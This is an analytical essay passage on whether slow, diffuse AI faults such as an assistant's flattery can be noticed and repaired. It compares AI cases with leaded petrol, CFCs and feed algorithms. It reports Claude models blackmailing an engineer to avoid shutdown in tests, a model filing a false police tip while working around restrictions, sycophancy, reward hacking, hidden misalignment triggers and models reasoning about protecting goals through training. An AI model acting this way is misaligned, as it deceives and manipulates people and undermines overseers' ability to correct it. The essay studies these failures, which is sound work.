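People do not always notice sharp errors quickly. During a test in July 2026, an Anthropic model was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing through a Philadelphia police website. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. The police criticized the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

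The error was a single event with an exact date and a victim who had good reason to object, but it still went unreported for 81 days. The spam label probably explains much of the delay, because a tip that nobody read did no visible harm. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) discloses the case along with several others, and puts the real-world impact of all those identified so far at "minimal". Optimists can say, probably correctly, that people miss small events because they are small, and that a tip that sent detectives after an innocent person would have come to light much sooner. But this means that a lack of complaints is poor evidence of a lack of errors, even when the errors are of the kind that is easiest to detect.

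Tracing the tip was simple once Anthropic had told the police what to look for. The tip was in police records and plainly false, and nobody had to compare millions of people to show where it had come from. The company linked most of the behaviour in its report to a tendency to work around restrictions when the model could not complete a task, and said it was changing its training. The flattering assistant's makers would also have complete logs, but they could search them for years without finding one answer that was clearly the mistake.

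## Can the damage be undone once the error is found?

Suppose the makers of the flattering assistant discover the flattery ten years after it began. They can replace the model overnight, but the people who took its advice have already changed, and so have the arrangements that grew up around it. Schools may use it to mark essays, banks may accept business plans it has approved, and many users would leave if it became blunter. The company can't give back the ten years in which a user might have learned to judge their own work, and it has no authority over the schools and banks. The worked model used a single healing rate for all of this, though an AI model, a person and an institution recover in quite different ways.

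Nearly every serious harm is permanent in the sense that its victims may never recover, as when someone opens a café on bad advice and loses their house. A harm is permanent for a civilisation only if it keeps damaging people born long after someone found the cause. Evidence that victims never recover is a good reason to prevent a harm, but it isn't evidence that their society can't recover.

### Restoring a model and retraining it

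OpenAI could quickly undo the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o too flattering, because it still had a better earlier version. Developers couldn't do this if the error had lasted ten years, because every version recent enough to be useful would have the same flaw. They would have to train the flattery out instead.

Anthropic tried a repair of this kind after its Claude 4 models, in tests with fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute the behaviour largely to a gap in training. Claude's alignment training had consisted almost entirely of chats, whereas the tests gave it tools and let it act. In that unfamiliar setting, it apparently reverted to patterns from the text it was first trained on, which included a lot of science fiction about treacherous machines. It misbehaved more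 when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The obvious repair was to train the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced misbehaviour in the tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethical obligations reduced it to 3%, and more of these examples reduced it to about 1%. However, training on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve results on separate audits of other behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released after this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models trained differently. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

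Another repair worked better. It trained the model on examples in which the user, rather than the assistant, faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. With about a twenty-eighth as much data, the model matched the best of the earlier training on the tests and did better on the audits. The quality of the answers was crucial. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave), the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

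This suggests that penalising the flattering assistant for praising bad business plans might fix only its advice about business plans. Its makers could instead train it on explanations of why people need honest judgements, then test it on subjects the training never mentioned, such as essays and quarrels.

But documents about good behaviour do not always have such broad effects. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment on three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well, another on as many about AIs that chose badly, and the third on neither. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. Afterwards they differed on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents. In more realistic conversations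 the first two copies scored about the same, and when the models worked as agents the three showed no clear difference.

OpenAI tested only one collection of documents and left out safety training, so its result is compatible with Anthropic's. The result is also reassuring in one respect, because the documents about bad AIs did no lasting damage either. On one benchmark, the model trained on them behaved better than the model trained on documents about good AIs.

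Anthropic's own researchers do not treat the success of *Teaching Claude Why* as typical. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment training can end up with different values, depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand. A repair that worked on one model may therefore have a different effect on its successor.

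### Faults that stay hidden after a repair

A model can pass standard tests after retraining and still have some of the original fault. Training a model to write code with security holes is known to make it misbehave on subjects unrelated to code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o this way and then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The misbehaviour almost disappeared on the standard questions. But when they told the model to format its answers like code, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as on the standard questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

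In another of their experiments, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to somebody bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

The repair in the code experiment removed most of the misbehaviour even when the cue was present, leaving a low rate of 0.41%. But if one in a hundred conversations contained the cue, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still give about 4,100 misaligned answers daily, while the developer's standard tests showed no problem.

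Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They misaligned small open models on a single type of task, such as giving medical advice, and then retrained them on good examples. Most sets of good examples brought misaligned answers close to zero on 240 questions covering 29 subjects, even when the examples came from a different task. An average over broad questions could still miss a fault that appears only with a particular cue, but the result suggests that developers can repair a good deal of the damage without knowing exactly how the fault arose.

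However, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked inside models that developers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity, and found that most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

Faults that have a good test are becoming easier to repair. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on ten such faults, including sycophancy. An agent would propose a training method, try it for about half an hour on a single chip, and use the score to improve the next attempt. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The improvements also held on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits and on larger models. This is direct evidence that retraining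 can reduce sycophancy. But the study covered only faults that public benchmarks could already measure. Nobody will have a benchmark for a subtler fault, such as an assistant being slightly too encouraging about cafés, until somebody suspects it.

Retraining could also fail because a model resists it. In 2026, developers and outside researchers reported rare cases in which models reasoned about how their behaviour in training would change them or their successors. A model that did this reliably might protect a bad goal by behaving well until training ended. But mild flattery can persist for years without any such strategy.

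### Errors that pass to other models

Repairing one model does not repair other models that have learned from it. Developers often train a "student" model on the output of a "teacher", which is a cheap way to pass on abilities. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that this can also pass on traits that leave no visible trace in the data. They told a teacher that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then took the same original model the teacher was based on and trained it, as the student, on the numbers alone. The student began to prefer owls. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way.

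Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student model and its teacher share a starting point, one sufficiently small step of training on anything the teacher produces moves the student's internal settings towards the teacher's. So the makers of the flattering assistant might remove its flattery and then find the same habit in a model that had learned arithmetic from it two years earlier, and reading the arithmetic would not reveal the cause.

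Later experiments suggest that the danger has limits. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that traits transfer much more weakly between different models than between copies of the same one. Some traits also transfer more easily than others. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), a teacher model's knowledge of test questions transferred to its students by every route tested, but a hidden trigger that made the teacher refuse requests transferred only weakly through the text it wrote.

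Nief, Fu and colleagues go further in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). LoRA is a low-compute form of training that leaves the original model unchanged and adjusts a small add-on. In their experiments, the hidden transfer disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended heavily on context. In one set-up, a student model mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as its training, but in only 13% when the instruction was missing, compared with 9% before training.

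Askin and colleagues found that misalignment can pass from teacher to student even when the student writes all the practice answers and the teacher only rates how likely it would have been to write them. But they too trained LoRA add-ons, so their result does not answer Nief and colleagues. Flattery probably spreads little through hidden transfer anyway. A student can copy flattering answers directly, which works between any two models, and a developer who checks the answers with user ratings will keep them.

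If a trait does pass on invisibly, developers may still be able to find it without knowing what it is. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) reason that a teacher's hidden trait should affect its students by about the same amount whatever the subject, while useful skills vary by subject. So they train copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher and compare how the copies' settings change.

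Suppose that in five copies the trait changes the settings by 1.1, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9 units in one direction, while coding skill changes them by 2, 8, 5, 1 and 9 units in another. The skill's average effect is five times larger, so an ordinary average would mostly show the skill. The method divides each average by the variance of the five numbers, which measures how much they differ. The trait scores 1/0.008 = 125 and the skill scores 5/10 = 0.5, so the trait stands out. With real models, the calculation also has to allow for changes that tend to occur together. Developers can then exaggerate the direction they have found to see what it does, and remove it if they don't like the result.

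Egan and colleagues recovered hidden animal preferences in this way and suppressed them with almost no loss of ability. But the method always returns some direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret it. It also works only for traits that are absent from the starting model and unnecessary for the tasks. Flattery may meet neither condition, since Yao and colleagues found deference in raw models, and developers reward flattery whenever they score a task by user approval.

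### Lead and ozone

Leaded petrol and ozone depletion are the usual examples of slow, diffuse damage that people eventually dealt with. Neither involved AI or a goal error, but both show how long it takes to undo effects on people and the world after someone finds the cause.

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. Doctors already knew lead was poisonous, and in 1924 five workers died at a New Jersey plant that made the additive. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol, and many cars would need it, before the public and the government noticed. A government committee nevertheless found no good grounds for a ban, and for decades the industry paid for most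 of the research into the product's safety. The United States began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to lead, mostly from petrol, had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points. That is about 2.6 points each, or a sixth of a standard deviation, which is too little to notice in any one person. The adults who lost those points will not get them back. But the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, and children born since have largely escaped the damage, so the country is recovering as new generations replace older ones.

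Midgley also helped develop the first chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators from about 1930 and later in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol in 1987, only 13 years after the hypothesis, and every country has since joined. But CFCs stay in the air for decades, and a United Nations assessment published in 2023 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level in about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

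The correction lag for ozone depletion, from the first use of CFCs to the recovery over Antarctica, is roughly 135 years, longer than for leaded petrol. Yet the response to ozone depletion is rightly famous as a political success. The lag is long partly because nobody suspected a problem for over forty years, and partly because the atmosphere recovers slowly whatever governments do.

Governments had several advantages with ozone that they lacked with lead. A known chemical reaction connected one family of gases, CFCs, to the damage, a few companies made most of them, substitutes were within reach, and the hole was striking and easy to see on a map. Children also took in lead from paint and pipes, which made it easier for the industry to deny that petrol was to blame. The harm from flattery is similarly hard to attribute, but as with CFCs, a few companies make most of the popular assistants,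 so a handful of decisions could stop most of the flattery.

People might recover from flattery faster than from lead, because an adult can learn to take criticism but can't reverse the brain damage lead caused in childhood. However, the arrival of a new generation may do less to repair the harm from flattery. Children born after the ban on leaded petrol breathe cleaner air whatever their parents were exposed to, but even after the assistant became honest, children would still learn from parents and teachers who had spent years being told their work was excellent.

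### Switching off a feed

A field experiment on the social network X gives more direct evidence about whether people change back when an algorithm stops influencing them. Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler, Philine Widmer and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya report it in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026). In 2023 they randomly assigned almost 5,000 active American users to either the algorithmic feed, which chooses posts for each user, or a chronological feed, and measured their opinions about seven weeks later.

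People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became more engaged and moved towards conservative positions, for example on which policies mattered most, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Those who switched the algorithm off did not move back by a comparable amount. Neither change significantly affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side.

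The researchers found a likely reason for the difference. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and people began to follow those accounts. After they switched the algorithm off, their chronological feed still showed posts from those accounts, so part of the algorithm's influence remained in the list of accounts they followed.

This is good evidence that switching off a system doesn't necessarily undo its effects, though the experiment did not turn the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Those who turned it off had typically used it for much longer than seven weeks and might have needed longer than that to change back. Their opinions might also have settled before the study began, in which case seven weeks of either feed would have made little difference. The same result could occur without a goal error.

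The result is partly hopeful, because a company that understood the mechanism could invite users to review the accounts they followed. The flattering assistant might need a similar repair, because many assistants keep notes on what each user likes. An honest new model that read ten years of notes on a user's preference for encouragement could easily start flattering them again. Deleting those notes would be simple for a company that thought of it, but the user's choice of friends, career or business partner would be hard to reverse.

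### When people come to depend on the error

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Henderson had made the same prediction in 1925 about cars that needed leaded petrol.

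Collingridge advised people to choose technologies that are easy to change and to keep their options open, so that they could easily correct mistakes whenever they came to light. He did not think better forecasts would solve the problem. In software, following his advice is often easy. The makers of the assistant could keep rival models in service, let users move their records elsewhere and discourage schools from relying on a single product. But these measures cost money when nobody can point to a problem, and a company with a popular product gains from making it hard to leave.

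The retirement of GPT-4o shows how dependence can delay a change. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT's menu on 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Many users protested, and some felt they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, though that is still hundreds of thousands of people.

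An optimist can point out that users' attachment delayed the retirement by only about six months, and that nearly everyone had moved on before it came. But OpenAI said the protests had shaped the personality of its later models, so the users who liked GPT-4o's warmth had some influence over what replaced it. The case is an imperfect test of correction because in August OpenAI was replacing an old product, not withdrawing a faulty one. A company that wanted to make its assistant less flattering would face the same protests, but they would be about the correction itself.

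People's beliefs could also come to depend on language models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes a loop in which models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to users, and later train on what those users write. Each time round, a belief can seem to gain independent support. Suppose a piece of evidence raises the odds of a claim from even to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If the same evidence comes back through the assistant five times and a user treats it as new each time, the odds rise to 64 to 1, or 98%, even though there is no new evidence.

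Qiu and colleagues reproduced the loop in simulations, then looked for signs of it in a large public collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. They found sudden, lasting drops in the variety of ideas in users' messages after OpenAI released new versions, as the hypothesis predicts. But a new version can also attract different users or lead the same users to bring different tasks, and someone who starts using a chatbot for more routine work has not narrowed their beliefs. The conversations also covered only about a year and came from people who chose a free research service, who may differ from the public. The simulations show that the loop is possible, and the drops in variety justify further study, but neither is strong evidence that false beliefs have become locked in.

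The loop can occur without a goal error, because a model that reported popular opinion exactly as its developers intended could still contribute to it. A flattering assistant would strengthen the loop by agreeing with whatever each user already believed. Retraining it on recent text would then be a poor repair, since much of that text would come from people whose beliefs it had reinforced.

### Institutions that could last

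Old institutions lose their hold partly because people die. A dictator's successor wants different things, officials forget why a rule exists, and young people rebel. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove these sources of change. An institution staffed by AI systems could store a detailed account of its aims and copies of the minds that best understood them, and consult those copies when the aims needed interpreting. If its staff began to drift from those aims, it could replace them from the stored originals.

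Digital storage makes this more plausible. Suppose each copy of a record has a one-in-a-million chance of developing a particular error between checks. If the institution keeps three copies that fail independently and always follows the majority, the chance that most copies contain that error is about three in a trillion, and more copies reduce it further. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and gave it the means to defend itself.

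That is a demanding condition, and they do not predict that anyone will meet it. Their argument also assumes that developers can make AI systems pursue stated aims faithfully, so such an institution could go wrong without a goal error if its founders chose bad aims. But any goal error the founders had overlooked would last as long as everything else, because this kind of storage preserves the original along with its errors. Restoring an old version, which let OpenAI undo its mistake with GPT-4o, would here undo every correction. Diffuse errors would be the most likely to survive, since the founders would presumably have fixed any obvious ones first.

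The founders could give later generations a right to change the institution's aims. This would help only if those generations could still notice the error and had enough power to use the right, which is doubtful if people's votes and work no longer count for much. Such an institution could therefore make a slow, diffuse error permanent for a civilisation and not only for its victims. But creating it would take a deliberate and very large political decision, which people would have plenty of time to argue about. Harms like lead poisoning need no such decision, and societies have so far recovered from them more easily.

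### How good is the record?

Optimists reply that people have eventually curbed most past diffuse harms, and they see no reason why AI should be different. Countries took the lead out of petrol and phased out CFCs, and many also cleaned up their air, banned asbestos and cut smoking. These corrections often took far too long, but civilisation survived and grew richer.

One weakness of this record is that it contains only harms that somebody noticed and traced to a cause. Suppose a society suffers 100 diffuse harms, discovers half of them and curbs 80% of those. The success rate in its histories will be 80%, but the true rate is 40%. This is survivorship bias, the mistake of looking only at the cases that made it through some selection. The harm from the flattering assistant might be among the 50 that go undiscovered.

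The record also looks less impressive if we start from the warnings instead of the successes. A British factory inspector reported the dangers of asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain completed its ban in 1999, but other countries still use asbestos. Researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer in 1950, and tobacco still kills millions of people a year. Alexander Fleming warned in 1945 that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria, and by one estimate resistance directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019. The climate is still warming more than a century after the first calculation of the greenhouse effect. Of six warnings, counting lead and ozone, only those two led to a nearly worldwide correction. Six famous cases prove little, and they too are a biased sample, since people tend to forget warnings that turned out to be wrong.

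The historical record is also biased because nobody can write the history of a civilisation that a diffuse harm destroyed completely. The survival of our civilisation therefore tells us less than it seems to about how dangerous such harms are. But if diffuse harms often came close to destroying everyone, we would expect many to have ruined whole countries in the past two centuries, and most familiar examples shortened lives and lowered abilities while their societies carried on.

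Optimists could answer much of the criticism with a better sample. They could take every warning about a diffuse harm that scientists published in, say, 1950, including the mistaken ones, and find out what happened to each. This would give them a success rate that does not depend on which stories people remember, and an estimate of how long correction normally takes. The sample would still leave out harms that nobody warned about.

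## Does capability grow faster than correction works?

Leaded petrol changed little during the fifty years people argued about it, but AI companies replace their models every few months. If it took ten years to find the flattery in the assistant, the version that started it would have been replaced long before, and its successors could have spread the fault to schools and banks that never used the original. In the worked model, the time left for repair depended mainly on how fast the system's reach was growing. Reach is hard to measure, so arguments about speed usually rely on figures for what AI systems can do.

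### Two measures of capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before they answer. Models without that ability improved by 6 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November 2026, five points above the previous best. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 in September 2024, and a steady rise of 14 points a year from there would have reached about 167 by the date of the record, which therefore came roughly six months early. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is only one data point.

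Progress may be speeding up again. The research non-profit METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a similar index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought that help from AI probably explained much of the speedup, but it had no decisive evidence. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a more ordinary explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of short posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it started training models to reason, and Anthropic's may have doubled a year later for the same reason. Which explanation is right matters for correction, because the pace could keep rising if AI is speeding up AI research, whereas a company that adopts a rival's method late gets that boost only once.

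The other measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures for 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of its code (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, then at the newer rate each year's models give the correct next piece of code a probability about 17% higher than the previous year's models did, compared with about 2% higher at the older rate.

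In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this view, the steep fall is partly the result of that backlog. This explanation seems at least as likely as a lasting change of pace, and a few months of data can't settle which is right.

Loss and ECI scores often diverge. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The company's ECI scores rose from 126 to 153 over that period, mostly because of later stages of training, which loss doesn't measure. In 2026, however, loss broke from its trend while the ECI did not. METR has suggested that the gap may arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers,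 according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), but this is still a hypothesis.

Neither measure shows how fast harm is growing. Suppose a new version of the flattering assistant is better at analysing business plans. It might warn users about more weak plans, or it might argue more convincingly that they will succeed, and its ECI score could rise either way. Pretraining loss is even less informative about flattery. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers teach a model to be helpful and honest. A company could therefore train an assistant to flatter twice as much without changing its pretraining loss.

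The size of an ECI point depends on how Epoch AI constructs the scale, so 14 points a year can't be used as a growth rate in the worked model. High scores also don't guarantee that a model can do a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

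### Gradual progress can still be fast

Iterative correction works best if each AI system is only somewhat more capable than the last. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) is Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI. It explicitly assumes that capability will not make large, sudden jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase fairly smoothly.

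DeepMind relies on this to test its safety methods on each generation of models and discover mistaken assumptions as capability increases. It also means the methods don't have to work on arbitrarily capable systems, so DeepMind can prepare for the next few steps and leave the rest for later.

But the assumption is that progress is gradual relative to inputs, not time. DeepMind also considers it plausible that AI will speed up research, in which case the same gradual steps would take fewer months. If gw is right about OpenAI, the steep fall in loss fits the assumption well, because two years of research produced a matching improvement. Everyone outside the company still had only months to adjust to it.

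Gradual progress also helps most with faults that developers can already see. For example, capability can grow gradually across a long series of slightly flattering models without giving anyone a reason to look for the flattery.

### Does harm have to wait for adoption?

An AI system can't do much damage until people use it. Kapoor and colleagues expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change, and they give medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still needs years of clinical trials. By the same reasoning, a goal error in a drug-designing system would reach patients slowly, after many people had checked its work. If this is true in general, the steep capability figures are mostly irrelevant to how long people have to correct an error.

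Adoption has nevertheless been fast. Among American employees who can do most of their work remotely, the share using AI rose from 28% in mid-2023 to 66% in a Gallup poll that Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* reported in early 2026. That is a doubling time of about two years. In the worked model, damage locks in at four times the level at which people notice it, so if reach doubled every two years, there would be at most four years for repair.

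Growth of this kind has to stop, because a 66% share of employees can't double. But AI's reach can keep growing as each person relies on it more. The computing capacity the world adds each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Some of that capacity goes to training new models, but much of it lets the same users hand over more of their work.

Kapoor and colleagues could reply that reorganising a company around a chatbot takes much longer than starting to use one. That is a good reason to doubt predictions that AI will transform the economy within a couple of years, but it is less reassuring about flattery. Organisations slow the adoption of systems that act through them, and a flattering assistant mostly reaches its users directly. A hospital has to buy a diagnostic system, test it and train its staff, while somebody who wants praise for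 a business plan only has to open an app.

Slow organisations could then delay correction without delaying adoption, because individuals would take up the assistant faster than the regulators, courts and schools that might correct it could respond.

### How long corrections take

The table divides some correction lags into noticing, deciding and repairing. Noticing lasts from the start of the harm to the first serious warning, deciding lasts from that warning to the first effective action, and repairing lasts from that action until the repair has taken effect.

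| Case | Noticing | Deciding | Repairing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery (2025) | 3 days | a few hours | 2 days | 5 days |
| Claude's false police tip (2026) | up to 81 days | included in the 81 days | unfinished when disclosed | over 81 days |
| Leaded petrol in the United States | 2 years | about 50 years | about 20 years | 73 years |
| Asbestos in Britain | ended by 1898 | 101 years, including repair | included in the 101 years | over 101 years |
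| CFCs and the ozone layer | about 44 years | 13 years | about 79 years | about 136 years |

The dates involve some judgement. Yandell Henderson warned about leaded petrol in 1925, but if noticing a problem requires solid evidence, much of the fifty years in the second column belongs in the first. The total for petrol also stops at the American ban and leaves out the harm that continued afterwards.

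Deciding to act took most of the time in the leaded petrol and asbestos cases, while noticing the problem and repairing the damage took most of it in the CFC case. Only the GPT-4o correction was fast at every step.

Correcting the flattering assistant would probably involve the slow parts of several cases. Only replacing the model would be quick. If the repair window were four years, a decision as slow as the one on CFCs would come nine years after the window closed, and repair would start only after that.

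AI law is not obviously faster. California passed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to be more open about safety, in September 2025, almost three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Transformer uses this delay to criticise Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants transparency laws first and stricter rules later but expects extremely powerful AI within one or two years. If a fairly light law takes almost three years, stricter ones will probably come too late on his timetable. The best ECI score rose from 126 to 150 between March 2023 and August 2025.

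One state law is a small sample. Governments can act within weeks in an emergency, but a diffuse error may never look like one.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Isaak Mengesha (2026) gives a more general reason for slow responses. Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect how companies, governments and others would respond together when one happens. The policies have clear triggers for some cases, such as a model reaching a dangerous level of skill, but not for others, including serious psychological harm that emerges in vulnerable people after long use. Preparing a joint response benefits everyone a little but places a heavy burden on a few organisations, so each has a reason to leave it to the others.

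Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to pool enough money to avert a simulated climate disaster. When players didn't know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among people who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. Companies facing a slow error are in a similar position, since nobody can tell them how much flattery a society can withstand.

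Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in specified scenarios. The proposal draws partly on public health, where international rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time. Such a registry could save months of negotiation after a warning, and including a scenario about gradual psychological harm would at least make companies think about that harm. But the registry could not shorten the noticing stage much, because someone would still have to recognise that the scenario had begun.

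Even a finished repair takes time to spread. Many users don't install a security fix as soon as a software company publishes it, and attackers can study the fix to find the flaw it repairs. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, used such fixes to break into six recent versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test, for about $1,000 each. These are security flaws, not goal errors, but in this case better AI makes a slow repair more dangerous.

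### Where AI speeds up repair

AI also makes some repairs much faster. The clearest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, whose AI agents reduced ten measurable faults in small open models and beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, and each agent cost about $4 an hour. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they tried roughly 150 methods per fault and kept the best, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues therefore treat it as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for methods and people refine those methods.

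The results varied widely between faults. For reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its target instead of doing what the user wants, the best method closed 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The figure was 82% for deception and 26% for sycophancy, the lowest of the ten faults. The agents used different models for different faults, so the ranking is rough, but it gives little reason to expect sycophancy to be easy to correct.

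In a further experiment, they had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap on all ten faults together. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. If weaker models can do this for stronger ones, repair might keep up with capability, at least for faults like these.

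But retraining was already one of the quickest parts of correcting the flattering assistant. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast faults that nobody has a benchmark for yet, based on the faults found in earlier generations. That might work for faults that resemble known ones, but the record of an earlier generation will not include the faults that everyone missed.

Delayed feedback also slows the search for corrections. The agents could make rapid progress because each trial took about half an hour. Five agents working in parallel tried 221 methods against sycophancy, in about 44 rounds. If each trial had to last a year to show whether users' judgement was getting worse, 44 rounds would take 44 years. Developers could run all the trials at once, but then they couldn't use the results of one to design another. Chen and colleagues raise a milder version of this concern,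 that some faults may appear only when agents work for days, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

Short tests could replace the long ones if somebody knew which short tests to trust. Choosing them takes judgement about research, and AI systems are much weaker at that. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this judgement in *TASTE* (August 2026) by asking models to choose one safety research proposal from each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans.

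With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on that 60% is about plus or minus ten percentage points, so even the best model may have been little better than chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Some of the experts' labels may also be wrong, since humans are expected to match them only about three times in four. Even so, this skill has so far shown no visible improvement despite a rapid rise in general capability.

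Kapoor and colleagues see the same pattern more widely and describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. In their first experiments with open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced. This somewhat eases the fear that AI will soon improve itself without help, but it also weakens the case for automated correction, because finding an unsuspected fault is an open-ended task, while many of the tasks that make models more capable have checkable results.

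AI therefore repairs faults best when people can already measure them, and people have not yet managed to measure diffuse errors. If somebody built a good test for mild flattery, the advantage would quickly shift toward correction, because agents could then work on reducing the flattery for a few dollars an hour.

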